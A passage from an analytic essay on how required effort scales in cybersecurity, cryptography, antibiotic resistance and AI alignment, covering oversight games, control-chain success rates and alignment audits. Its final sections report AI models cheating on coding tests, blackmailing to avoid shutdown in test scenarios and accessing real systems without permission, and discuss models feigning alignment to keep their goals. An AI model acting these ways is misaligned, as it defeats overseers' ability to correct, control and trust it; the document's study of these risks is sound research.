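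The pessimistic case is that attackers benefit first. Until defenders have found half the flaws, equal growth on both sides gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Rescorla credits the security researcher Ross Anderson with the argument that attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. AI can also help people find flaws faster without helping hospitals and water plants install patches faster.

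The companies' letter predicts more attacks, and more complicated ones, and warns that organisations have only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A statement from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had given the same timescale in June: "The timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Some signatories of the letter sell AI or security products, so they gain from a sense of urgency, but the danger they describe is the one the model predicts for the early phase.

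Both cases can be right at different times, and the model roughly shows how long the bad phase lasts. With equal efforts, an attacker has as many usable flaws when each side finds 6 per cent of the pool as when each finds 94 per cent. If the 5.7 per cent from the RAND study is a fair measure of where defenders stood before AI, equal growth leaves them better off only after both sides can find more than about 94 per cent of all flaws. Using the 40 per cent that eventually became public instead, the threshold is 60 per cent. Neither figure was meant for this purpose, and the calculation ignores new flaws. A very large jump in capability could get both sides through this phase quickly, whereas slow progress would prolong it.

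A rising number of patched flaws could mean that defenders are close to finishing or that the pool of flaws is larger than anyone had thought. Searching the same unchanged code repeatedly with stronger tools would give better evidence. If each new tool finds fewer flaws than the last, the pool is probably running out. Ozment and Schechter's study came close to this design but lacked a measure of effort. AI makes effort easier to measure because developers can record how much computing each search used.

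For someone funding defence, total past spending on a program's security is therefore a poor guide to the value of spending more. It matters more whether the code is still changing and whether the funder can pay for a complete search. Half the money may buy much less than half the security, as with the problems that had an added burden.

### Cryptography and the advantage of longer keys

In cryptography, defenders have usually stayed ahead with little effort. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of binary digits (bits). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work for an attacker who has to try them all, but it adds very little work for the user. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, needs about 40 per cent more computation with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key, while the number of possible keys grows by a factor of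 2^128.

In Tullock's contest, a defender has to double its effort whenever the attacker does, but here it only has to add one bit to its key. If attackers' computing power doubled every 18 months, 128 extra bits would offset 192 years of growth. The defender's required effort therefore hardly rises, even as the attacker keeps improving. An adaptive opponent makes a problem require much more effort only if countering each improvement takes about as much effort as making it.

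This advantage lasts only while attackers have no better method than trying keys. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the US government had asked them to pause the work.

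Because the weaknesses have always existed, finding them is a fixed-target problem, like proving a theorem. The one-over-resources rule should therefore describe codebreaking fairly well. The more attacks a cipher has survived, the less likely the next unit of effort is to break it. Similarly, according to the joint statement, systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

But the rule also shows that this trust is fragile when effort increases suddenly. Suppose a cipher has an undiscovered weakness, and the total effort needed to find it could be anything from the effort spent so far to a million times as much, with equal probability for each doubling. Increasing the total by one per cent then gives a 0.07 per cent chance of finding the weakness. Increasing it tenfold gives a 17 per cent chance, however old the cipher is. AI can increase attackers' effective effort that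 much in a short time, and a long record of safety under human attack gives little assurance that the cipher would withstand the increase.

The companies and the US government recommend switching to post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to withstand quantum computers. Its standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Switching is a large burden, but each system needs to do it only once unless somebody breaks the new standards too. It also makes much of the attackers' earlier work useless, because they then have to break different standards.

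But newer cryptography has usually survived less scrutiny, so by the same rule the next unit of effort spent attacking it is more likely to succeed. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped them significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use was affected, and the December findings leave the official post-quantum standards intact.

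## Antibiotic resistance: when using a solution weakens it

Unlike rival lobbyists and hackers, bacteria can't respond to research. An unused antibiotic provokes no resistance, however much its discovery cost. The required effort rises once patients take the drug, and the more people it treats, the sooner it stops working.

*Economics of Antibiotic Resistance* (Laxminarayan and Brown, 2000) describes how using an antibiotic makes it less effective. About one bacterium in a million is resistant to a given antibiotic before anyone has used it. Treatment kills the susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones survive and multiply, and with enough treatment they take over the population. Mutations create further resistant variants. Bacteria also pass resistance genes to one another on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can move between species, so a gene that spread in a harmless gut bacterium can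 end up in a dangerous one.

Old hospital samples fit this account. *Genomic resistance in historical clinical isolates increased in frequency and mobility* compares bacteria from before and after 1943, when penicillin came into clinical use. Some of the older bacteria already carried resistance genes, but the share with beta-lactamases, enzymes that destroy penicillin and related antibiotics, was significantly higher after 1943. The timing alone doesn't prove that penicillin caused the rise. Laxminarayan and Brown also cite a survey of hospital studies, some of which linked rising antibiotic use to rising resistance, while others linked falling use to falling resistance.

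The response exponent defined earlier should therefore relate the required effort to doses. Research affects it only through the doses that follow.

### Three tasks that people run together

"Solving antibiotic resistance" can mean finding one new drug, keeping infections treatable, or slowing resistance. The one-over-resources rule fits the first goal fairly well and the other two badly.

The effort needed to find one new drug is nearly fixed, because a molecule that kills a given bacterium doesn't become harder to find when chemists look for it. But the use of other people's drugs can increase that effort. *Can Competition Extend the Golden Age of Antibiotics?* (Eswaran and Gallini, 2017) discusses cross-resistance, in which use of one antibiotic makes bacteria resistant to another. For example, penicillin and its relatives attack bacteria in the same way, so one mutation may protect against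 several of them. If cross-resistance multiplies the effort a search needs, it acts as a growth factor and cancels out of the marginal return.

Keeping infections treatable is a continuing need, and only the drugs that still work count towards meeting it. Dividing by everything spent since penicillin would therefore undervalue the next drug.

The value of avoiding an unnecessary dose depends on how common resistance already is and how many doses everyone else is using, and hardly at all on past spending. A country that has spent nothing on slowing resistance could still have little to gain from it if its main drugs have already failed.

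### How quickly resistance has appeared

For *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development* (2022), Stennett, Back and Race searched the medical literature for when each of the 38 classes of antibiotic in clinical use was discovered, when it was first used against an infection, and when resistant bacteria from a patient were first reported. They found reports of resistance to 36 classes. The median gap between first use and first reported resistance, calculated from their dates, is four years, and the gap is ten years or less for 28 of the 36 classes.

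The gap has not shrunk. The median is four years for classes that doctors first used before 1960 and five years for later ones. But new classes have become rarer, with researchers discovering 24 of the 38 between 1943 and 1962 and only eight in the next sixty years.

A fixed pool of drugs could explain this slowdown, since the easiest ones to find may already have been found, as Princeton University (2014) notes in its summary of an article by Laxminarayan. Low expected profit is another explanation, because patients take antibiotics for only a short time and doctors hold the best new ones in reserve. *From discovery to preparedness* gives estimates of a newly approved antibiotic's net present value that range from a loss of $50 million to a gain of $100 million, compared with $700 million to over $1 billion for a typical cancer drug. The estimates come from different years and use different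 assumptions, but the gap is so large that even sizable errors would not close it.

A drug can stay useful long after resistance to it is first reported. Stennett and colleagues date the first clinical resistance to penicillin to 1945. Yet according to Eswaran and Gallini, only 0.02 per cent of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, resisted penicillin in American hospitals in 1987. By 2004 the figure was over 50 per cent. The date of first resistance also varies by source. *Mechanisms of Bacterial Resistance and Innovative Strategies to Overcome Antimicrobial Resistance* dates the first penicillin-resistant strains to 1942.

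Some antibiotics are exceptions. Doctors have used tyrothricin since 1941 without any report of clinical resistance, and resistance to the phenazines took 52 years to appear. Tyrothricin damages bacteria in several ways at once, and the phenazines probably do too. But doctors have used tyrothricin only on the skin, so low exposure may partly explain the lack of reported resistance. Low use probably also explains why the sulfones lasted 20 years, since doctors used them mainly against leprosy.

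### Infections, drugs in development and deaths

WHO's latest global surveillance report draws on more than 23 million infections from 104 countries, according to AMR Insights' *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025). In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections were resistant to antibiotics, as were about one in three urinary tract infections. Coverage is limited in Africa, the Americas and parts of Asia. Where tests are scarce, doctors may send samples mainly from patients whose first treatment has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is.

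Testing is still weak in most countries. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that only 36 per cent of countries have a national reference laboratory equipped to test selected bacteria and fungi. It also reports that 173 countries have a national plan against resistance, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 per cent of countries have both funded and fully carried out their plan.

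Europe has better data, and the results there are mixed. Infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, rose by an estimated 72 per cent between 2019 and 2025, against a target of a 5 per cent fall, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). Infections with *E. coli* that resist cephalosporins rose by more than 16 per cent, against a target of a 10 per cent fall. But bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter* have almost halved since their peak in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The rate for MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related drugs, also fell between 2019 and 2024, according to EconoTimes' *EU Drug-Resistant Bloodstream Infections Show Uneven Progress* (2026). A rise in resistant infections is therefore not inevitable, though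 better hygiene and less crowded hospitals could explain the improvements as easily as more careful use of antibiotics.

Few replacements are on the way. The number of antibacterial products in clinical development fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. Fifty of the 90 are traditional antibiotics, and the rest include antibodies and phages (viruses that attack bacteria). ESCMID's *WHO reports on antibacterial agents, diagnostics and AMR surveillance* adds that only 15 of the 90 are innovative and only five target the most critical resistant bacteria. The number of innovative products matters more than the total because bacteria may already resist a chemical relative of an existing drug.

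In 2021 bacterial resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths and played some part in 4.71 million, according to estimates in *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia*. The lower figure counts people who would have lived if their infection had been treatable, and the higher one counts everyone who died with a resistant infection. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* projects 39.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050 (range about 33 million to 46 million), as reported in EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026).

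That is about 1.5 million deaths a year, roughly a third more than in 2021. The figure is a projection based on the assumptions of a reference scenario, and it would change if new drugs or better hospital care arrived. It also relies on surveillance data, which are poorest in places where many people die of infections.

### Effectiveness as a resource that treatment uses up

Laxminarayan and Brown treat a drug's effectiveness like ore in a mine. Their model follows a hospital in which patients catch an infection, recover and can catch it again. Effectiveness is the share of infections that the drug can still cure. The other infections are resistant, and their share is r. Let one unit of use be enough to treat every infected patient for as long as a cure takes on average. If resistant bacteria are otherwise as fit as susceptible ones, the model implies that:

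each unit of use multiplies r/(1 − r) by e, or about 2.7

Suppose one infection in a million is resistant at the start. After 9.2 units of use, resistance is still only 1 per cent, and after another 4.6 units it reaches 50 per cent. Two thirds of the use before resistance reaches 50 per cent therefore happens while the drug still seems to work almost perfectly.

Adding up the successful treatments gives a simple result that Laxminarayan and Brown do not state. If the number of infected patients stays roughly constant, then:

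cures left in the drug = ln(1/r)

One unit is as many cures as there are infected patients at any one time. If one infection in a million is resistant when a drug is first used, the drug can provide 13.8 units of cures, and each tenfold rise in resistance uses up 2.3 units.

Preserving an old drug means getting more cures out of the same amount of use, mostly by not giving it to people it can't help, such as patients with viral infections. Suppose a preservation programme would stretch the remaining cures by a fraction s. The same money spent on research would add p to the chance of finding a new drug, which would start with a resistant share of r₀. Preserving is then worth more when:

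s × ln(1/r) > p × ln(1/r₀)

The table is based on the assumptions that the programme increases the old drug's remaining cures by a tenth and that the new drug would start at one in a million.

| Resistance to the old drug | Cures left in it | Chance of a new drug needed to match the programme |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13.8 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 5% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.7% |
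| 50% | 0.7 | 0.5% |

Preserving existing drugs is worth most when resistance is rare, which is also when it seems least urgent. Once half of infections are resistant, even a 1 per cent chance of a new drug is a better use of resources. If the search for a new drug follows the one-over-resources rule, a long search that has produced little lowers p and strengthens the case for preservation. Cross-resistance also strengthens it, because a new drug that 1 per cent of infections already resist would provide only a third as many cures and so would need three times the chance of success.

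The comparison leaves out some things a health service would care about. It counts a cure in thirty years as equal to a cure today. It also treats the two drugs as separate, although each makes the other less necessary, as One Health Trust (2014) says in its summary of Laxminarayan's work. A second good drug adds little while the first still cures nearly everyone, but it may be the only drug that works for a patient whose infection resists the first. According to Princeton University, Laxminarayan argued that proposed increases in subsidies for new antibiotics should come with more spending on conserving old ones.

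The biggest uncertainty is whether a drug can regain its effectiveness. Resistance sometimes slows bacteria's growth, so they lose out to susceptible ones when the drug isn't in use. In the model, this means resistance spreads if doctors treat more than a certain fraction of infected patients and declines if they treat fewer. Cutting use from just above this threshold to just below it can make a drug last when it would otherwise eventually fail, so the cut that crosses the threshold may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

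Laxminarayan and Brown found signs in 12 years of data from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle that resistance makes bacteria less fit when the antibiotic is absent. They set this disadvantage to zero in their model so that they could treat antibiotic effectiveness as a nonrenewable resource. They also note that drugs regain effectiveness far more slowly than they lose it, and that resistance returns faster the second time.

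At Harborview, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients, was susceptible to the antibiotic gentamicin in 81 per cent of cases and to tobramycin in 96 per cent. By the formula above, tobramycin had about twice as many cures left. If cost doesn't matter, the best policy under the model is to use only tobramycin until resistance to the two drugs is equal, and then to give some patients one drug and some the other.

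Cost did affect the best choice of drugs. A course of tobramycin cost $43, while a course of gentamicin cost less than a dollar. If both drugs start out equally effective, the hospital should use only gentamicin for the first nine months when a cure is valued at $200, but use both drugs almost from the beginning when it is valued at $2,000. These results apply to a closed hospital with little cross-resistance, and the model does not include the invention of new drugs.

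Outside hospitals, nobody manages an antibiotic's effectiveness as a limited resource. Patients and doctors have little reason to count the harm that a course of treatment does to future patients, and a company earns more by selling more. Eswaran and Gallini asked whether competition makes this worse. A rival drug takes customers from the first one, which slows resistance to it, but use of the rival can also make bacteria resistant to the first drug (cross-resistance). When cross-resistance is weak, competition makes the first drug last longer. They recommend adding payments that don't depend on sales, such as prizes, to the rewards for research, so that a company can recover its costs without selling so much that its drug stops working.

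### Holding the target still

Doctors can sometimes prevent resistance by giving a patient several drugs at once. Suppose resistance to each of two drugs arises independently in one in 100 million cells, and an infection contains a billion bacteria. About ten of them resist the first drug. If the patient takes the drugs one after the other, those ten survive the first drug and grow back to a billion, of which about ten also resist the second, so the second drug fails too.

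Resistance to both drugs arises in about one cell in 10^16. If the patient takes both from the start, the chance that even one bacterium survives is about one in ten million. An extra drug makes resistance to the whole combination many times rarer, much as an extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of possible keys.

Doctors learned both halves of this calculation from treating tuberculosis. Streptomycin, the first effective drug against the disease, belongs to a class that came into use in 1946. Stennett and colleagues date the first resistance to that class to the same year. Patients who took streptomycin alone often improved for a few months and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. British trials soon found that adding a second drug made such relapses much rarer. Treatment now usually begins with four drugs together. Bacteria have evolved resistance to each of them, but the combination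 still cures most patients decades after its introduction.

Two drugs would not be enough for a disease as common as tuberculosis, which makes about ten million people ill each year. At a billion bacteria per person, that is 10^16 bacteria, so on these round figures one bacterium resistant to both drugs would arise somewhere in the world every year. With three drugs, a bacterium resistant to all of them would take about 100 million years to arise.

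The protection disappears when only one of the drugs is working. If a patient's bacteria already resist isoniazid, a combination of isoniazid and rifampicin amounts to treatment with rifampicin alone, and the odds of resistance return to one in 10^8. Interrupted treatment and poor-quality drugs can have the same effect. Patients then infect others with bacteria that resist both drugs, and hundreds of thousands of people a year now develop tuberculosis that rifampicin cannot cure. Sometimes a single change makes bacteria resistant to two drugs. Stennett and colleagues cite research on tuberculosis bacteria that produce extra amounts of a protein called MmpL5, which protects them against both clofazimine and bedaquiline.

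HIV mutates much faster than bacteria, and an untreated patient produces billions of new viruses a day, so variants that resist any single drug usually exist before treatment begins. When doctors gave zidovudine alone in the late 1980s, the benefit was temporary. From 1996 they gave three drugs together, and deaths fell steeply in countries that could afford the treatment. Patients can now suppress the virus for decades. Suppression also slows the virus's evolution, because it mutates when it copies itself. The combination worked less well for patients who had already taken the drugs one at a time, since their viruses often resisted part of it. It also fails when patients miss doses or clinics run out of drugs.

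Combinations are much less reliable against hospital bacteria such as *Klebsiella*. Unlike the tuberculosis bacterium and HIV, these bacteria exchange plasmids. A single plasmid can carry resistance genes against several drugs, so a bacterium can acquire all those genes in one step, and the probabilities of resistance to each drug no longer multiply. Bacteria such as *E. coli* also live harmlessly in most people, as Laxminarayan and Brown point out, so they are exposed to antibiotics whenever someone takes a course for something else, usually one drug at a time.

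### Antibiotics that AI discovers

AI has begun to speed up the search for new antibiotics. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design new molecules, whereas earlier programs had mostly searched libraries of existing ones. Their candidates against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA are still in testing, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists invent new weapons against superbugs* (2026). The leading compounds have worked in mice.

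In October 2026, the start-up Radical Numerics announced that it had used AI to design a phage for one patient's *E. coli* infection, which had resisted both antibiotics and the available phages (Bender, 2026, *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection*). One case cannot show how often such a treatment works. But if designing phages becomes quick and cheap, doctors could replace them as bacteria adapt, much as manufacturers update influenza vaccines.

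AI can speed up the discovery of antibiotics but does not help bacteria, whereas in computer security it helps both sides. In the long run, the number of drug classes that still work is the number discovered per year multiplied by how many years each stays useful. If a class lasts 30 years, the discovery rate between 1943 and 1962 would sustain 36 working classes, compared with about four at the rate since 1962.

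AI could raise the discovery rate without raising the number of working drugs by as much. The eight antibiotic classes discovered since 1962 took a median of nine and a half years to reach first clinical use, and better molecular design shortens only part of that time. AI also does not make antibiotics profitable by itself. Doctors might prescribe more freely if new drugs were plentiful. If the discovery rate doubled and heavier use halved the time each drug stayed effective, the number of working drugs would not increase.

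AI could also slow the spread of resistance if it delivered several unrelated drugs at about the same time. Doctors could then use them only in combination, so that bacteria were never exposed to one of them alone. The owner of the first drug would have to wait for the second, and companies that already struggle to earn money from antibiotics have little reason to do that unless somebody pays them.

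## Does aligning AI get harder as AI becomes more capable?

Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Unlike antibiotics, alignment solutions don't become less effective through use, but while alignment researchers work, other people keep making AI more capable. Whether that increases the effort alignment requires depends partly on the goal of the research.

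Aligning a system with a particular level of ability, such as one that does research as well as a person, gets no harder when somebody builds a stronger system. Even aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, could take a fixed amount of work, however large. But keeping the world's most capable system aligned may get harder, because a new system becomes the most capable every few months, and each one may need more work than the last.

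People are also unsure how hard the problem was at the start. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, discusses a graph of possible difficulty levels that runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a notoriously hard question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo. Like the log-uniform prior, the graph treats the difficulty as fixed but uncertain over many orders of magnitude.

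Estimates of how hard alignment is can change even when the actual difficulty does not. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophic misalignment from scaling up text-prediction models alone. By late 2025, Hubinger had lowered this estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent because larger models had not shown the problem.

### Judging work that people understand less and less

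Alignment may take steadily more work as AI becomes more capable because of how developers align models today. They look at what a model does, decide whether it is acceptable and adjust the training. As models improve, more of their work becomes too complex for people to judge. Unless some other way of judging improves as fast, each new model needs more alignment work than the last, even if it is no more inclined to misbehave.

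Hubinger expects oversight based on behaviour to keep getting harder in this way, but thinks the difficulty has hardly begun. People use AI to help review what a model did because there is a lot to read, but they could still understand it themselves. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode". If both are right, success with current models is weak evidence of how steeply the required effort will rise later.

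Leike does report one early difficulty. Anthropic's researchers spent much of 2025 on oversight of hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers don't benefit from careful reasoning, so the choice of test tasks may partly explain the disappointing results.

One reply is that people can judge more with help than they can alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the assistant or the people did alone. The assistant made mistakes but wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment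 supports the reply only when the assistant's errors are honest.

There is another argument, unrelated to checking, that alignment takes more effort as models improve. A language model can play many characters, and training strengthens the ones that perform well. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training favours a character more like an AI from fiction. Hubinger argues that a stronger model can play a superintelligence well, and that a misaligned superintelligent character would be much harder to recognise. But an aligned superintelligent character would also perform well, so training could equally favour it. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect misalignment to be harder to find than to expect more of it.

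The required effort can rise even if checking gets no harder, because mistakes do more harm. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose the harm from each failure grows tenfold and people also give AI ten times as many tasks. To keep the total harm constant, the failure rate then has to fall a hundredfold. If alignment failures become rarer with testing as software defects do, that takes a hundred times as much testing. A developer who only wants to hold the failure rate constant doesn't need the extra testing, so people who disagree about whether alignment is getting harder may have different standards of success.

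### A jump that earlier work does not survive

The second position is that difficulty jumps at some level of capability. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the "sharp left turn". On this view, a system's abilities at some point begin to work well across almost every field, but the good behavior it learned in training carries over to new situations much less well, and many of the alignment properties that developers had relied on break.

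The usual argument for this difference is that failures lead a system to correct bad predictions and plans whatever its goal, but do not correct a bad goal in the same way. Human evolution is the standard example. Natural selection gave people a sex drive, which reliably led to children. After people became capable enough to invent contraception, the drive remained but led to children less reliably.

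If this is right, some alignment research that is useful now will lose its value all at once. Suppose nine tenths of the work so far is on methods that will stop working. Then only a tenth of the total effort counts, and the next unit of work on methods that will keep working is worth ten times what the one-over-resources rule gives when applied to total effort. Soares reviewed the research proposals of the time and concluded that the field was neglecting this problem, even though many people were working on alignment.

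Leike expects no such break, because he thinks the AI that eventually does alignment research will result from many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards at the same pace. Other critics point out that models have become far more capable without ruthlessly pursuing a single goal, and that they often behave more like a mixture of human characters. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because developers can examine and retrain a new model, whereas nothing in natural selection could check people's motives before they invented contraception.

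These replies weaken the case for a jump, but gradual growth in capability doesn't rule one out. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for a counting game in which the first player to say "21" wins. Skill at the game was flat among the weakest models, rose with general capability above a certain level, and flattened again once models had found the perfect strategy. Someone who tested only the weakest models would have missed the rise.

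Hubinger describes a possible jump in difficulty that depends on the kind of training as well as on capability. Developers have an incentive to train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, that reward gaining money and influence. Enough of this training could produce a system with lasting goals of its own, which would have a reason to appear aligned so that developers don't change them. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25 per cent, the highest of three routes considered. In late 2025 Hubinger still found it the most worrying, and developers had done too little such training to test it. If the danger comes from long tasks, developers have some control over when the jump happens, because they choose what to train models on.

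### Alignment that helps to maintain itself

A third group of researchers expects the requirement to stop rising, at least for people. Leike argues that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can check its work because it is in their own field. If people could in principle have found out how to align a superintelligence, this AI can too. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team co-led by Leike to pursue a similar plan, with a four-year deadline, according to AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview.

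This plan replaces a target that may keep moving with a fixed one. Hubinger supports it but doubts that the fixed target is as easy to reach as it looks. Some of the hard problems might appear before AI is good enough at research to help with them, and people would then have to solve them to align the AI researcher. And if companies are racing one another, the AI may have too little time to finish its research.

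A reader of Leike's essay raised a different problem. Science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If five reviewers each miss a subtle error 20 per cent of the time, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases when their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent of the time when they share the same blind spot. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, which would catch chance errors but not shared ones.

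Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave another reason to think that alignment might sustain itself. An agent with a slightly wrong version of its overseer's preferences would normally build successors with the same wrong version. A "corrigible" agent, one that helps people correct it, would prefer successors that share the overseer's real preferences, even if it knows them only roughly. Errors should therefore shrink over time. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano calling this a "broad basin of attraction". According to Longterm Wiki's summary, this means that researchers should focus on avoiding failures large enough to push a system out of the basin, and need not specify human values perfectly.

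A simple model shows what the claim requires. Suppose each generation of AI adds e units of error and passes on a fraction f of the error it inherited. If f is below one:

error after many generations = e / (1 − f)

Suppose each generation of AI adds one unit of error and multiplies the error it inherited by f. If f is 0.5, the error settles at two units and the task stops growing. If f is 1, the error reaches 10 units after ten generations, and if f is 1.2, it reaches 26. So a system doesn't have to be perfect to be in the basin where error levels off, but f has to stay below one as capability rises.

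*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), a reply to Christiano by Jeremy Gillen, describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design, work out what is wrong and fix it. They need corrigibility because an agent without it has reasons to interfere. On this reading, f depends on how well the engineers can find errors. Nobody can measure corrigibility directly, since much of it concerns the motive behind an action. Anyone defending the third position therefore has to answer the first, because if people get worse at judging what AI systems do, errors can build up even in systems that would have accepted correction.

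### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes with the difference in capability, using games between an overseer and an opponent, both played by language models. They let each model play each role against the others and turned the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

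An overseer 400 points below its opponent therefore wins 9 per cent of the time. These ratings measure skill in one role of one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

They then estimated how well a chain of oversight would work. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain works only if every step succeeds. The last column gives the chain's estimated success, using the number of steps that works best, when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

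| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gains more from general capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

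Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could be right half the time just by guessing. In most cases, the success rate falls further as the gap widens.

Adding intermediate systems between an overseer and a stronger opponent helps only if the oversight game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. Suppose the overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91 per cent of the time, and each side's skill at the game rises by one Elo point for every point of general capability. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate system halfway between them, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. If the game is instead even between equals, a direct attempt succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. Using each aligned system to help align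 the next therefore depends on oversight being easier than evading it when both sides are equally capable.

If both sides become more capable and the gap between them stays the same, oversight gets easier in three of these games and harder in Backdoor Code (third column). So the required effort could rise for some tasks and fall for others.

This design has the advantage of keeping the rules the same while capability varies, which comparisons between commercial models rarely do. But the opponents were playing assigned roles, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. Chatbot Arena's votes also partly reflect voters' taste. The results support the claim that a wider capability gap makes a fixed method of oversight less reliable. They cannot show whether the gap will widen or how much the methods will improve.

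Engels and colleagues also calculate how the risk of losing control accumulates over generations of AI. If each new generation brought a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations. At 1 per cent, that would take 69 generations. Developers have to keep the most capable system aligned at all times, so a constant level of safety eventually isn't enough. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved with each generation, however, the chance of never losing control would stay above 81 per cent.

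### Successive models on the same tests

AI models became more aligned during 2025 by the best measure then available, the automated audit. In these audits, one AI puts a model into scenarios designed to tempt it into bad behaviour, and another AI judges the result. Leike reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May, and that Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Some earlier models had been worse than their predecessors. Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and most models of that period would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

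Simple changes to the training data reduced that last kind of behaviour to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This is good evidence against the idea that more capable models are always less aligned. It is weaker evidence that the required effort has stopped rising, because developers were also working harder on alignment and learning how to do it. A test score depends on both the effort made and the effort required. If failures become rarer in proportion to the work done, and developers do three times the work but only halve the failure rate, the required effort has risen by half even though the score has improved.

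A better test would be to train a new model with last year's alignment methods and give it last year's audit. If the new model did worse than last year's model, the effort required for alignment would have risen.

A score near zero is also hard to interpret. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which is 3,000 failures in a million uses. If two models score zero, the test can't show which is better.

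The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (*System Card*, 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the higher risk rating to greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the rating doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 was less aligned than the model before it. Its results on standard tests of harmful requests were mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

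In those incidents, Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to security failures and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so its tests had found them, but that had not been enough to remove them. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence of the models' inclinations than of the risk to ordinary users.

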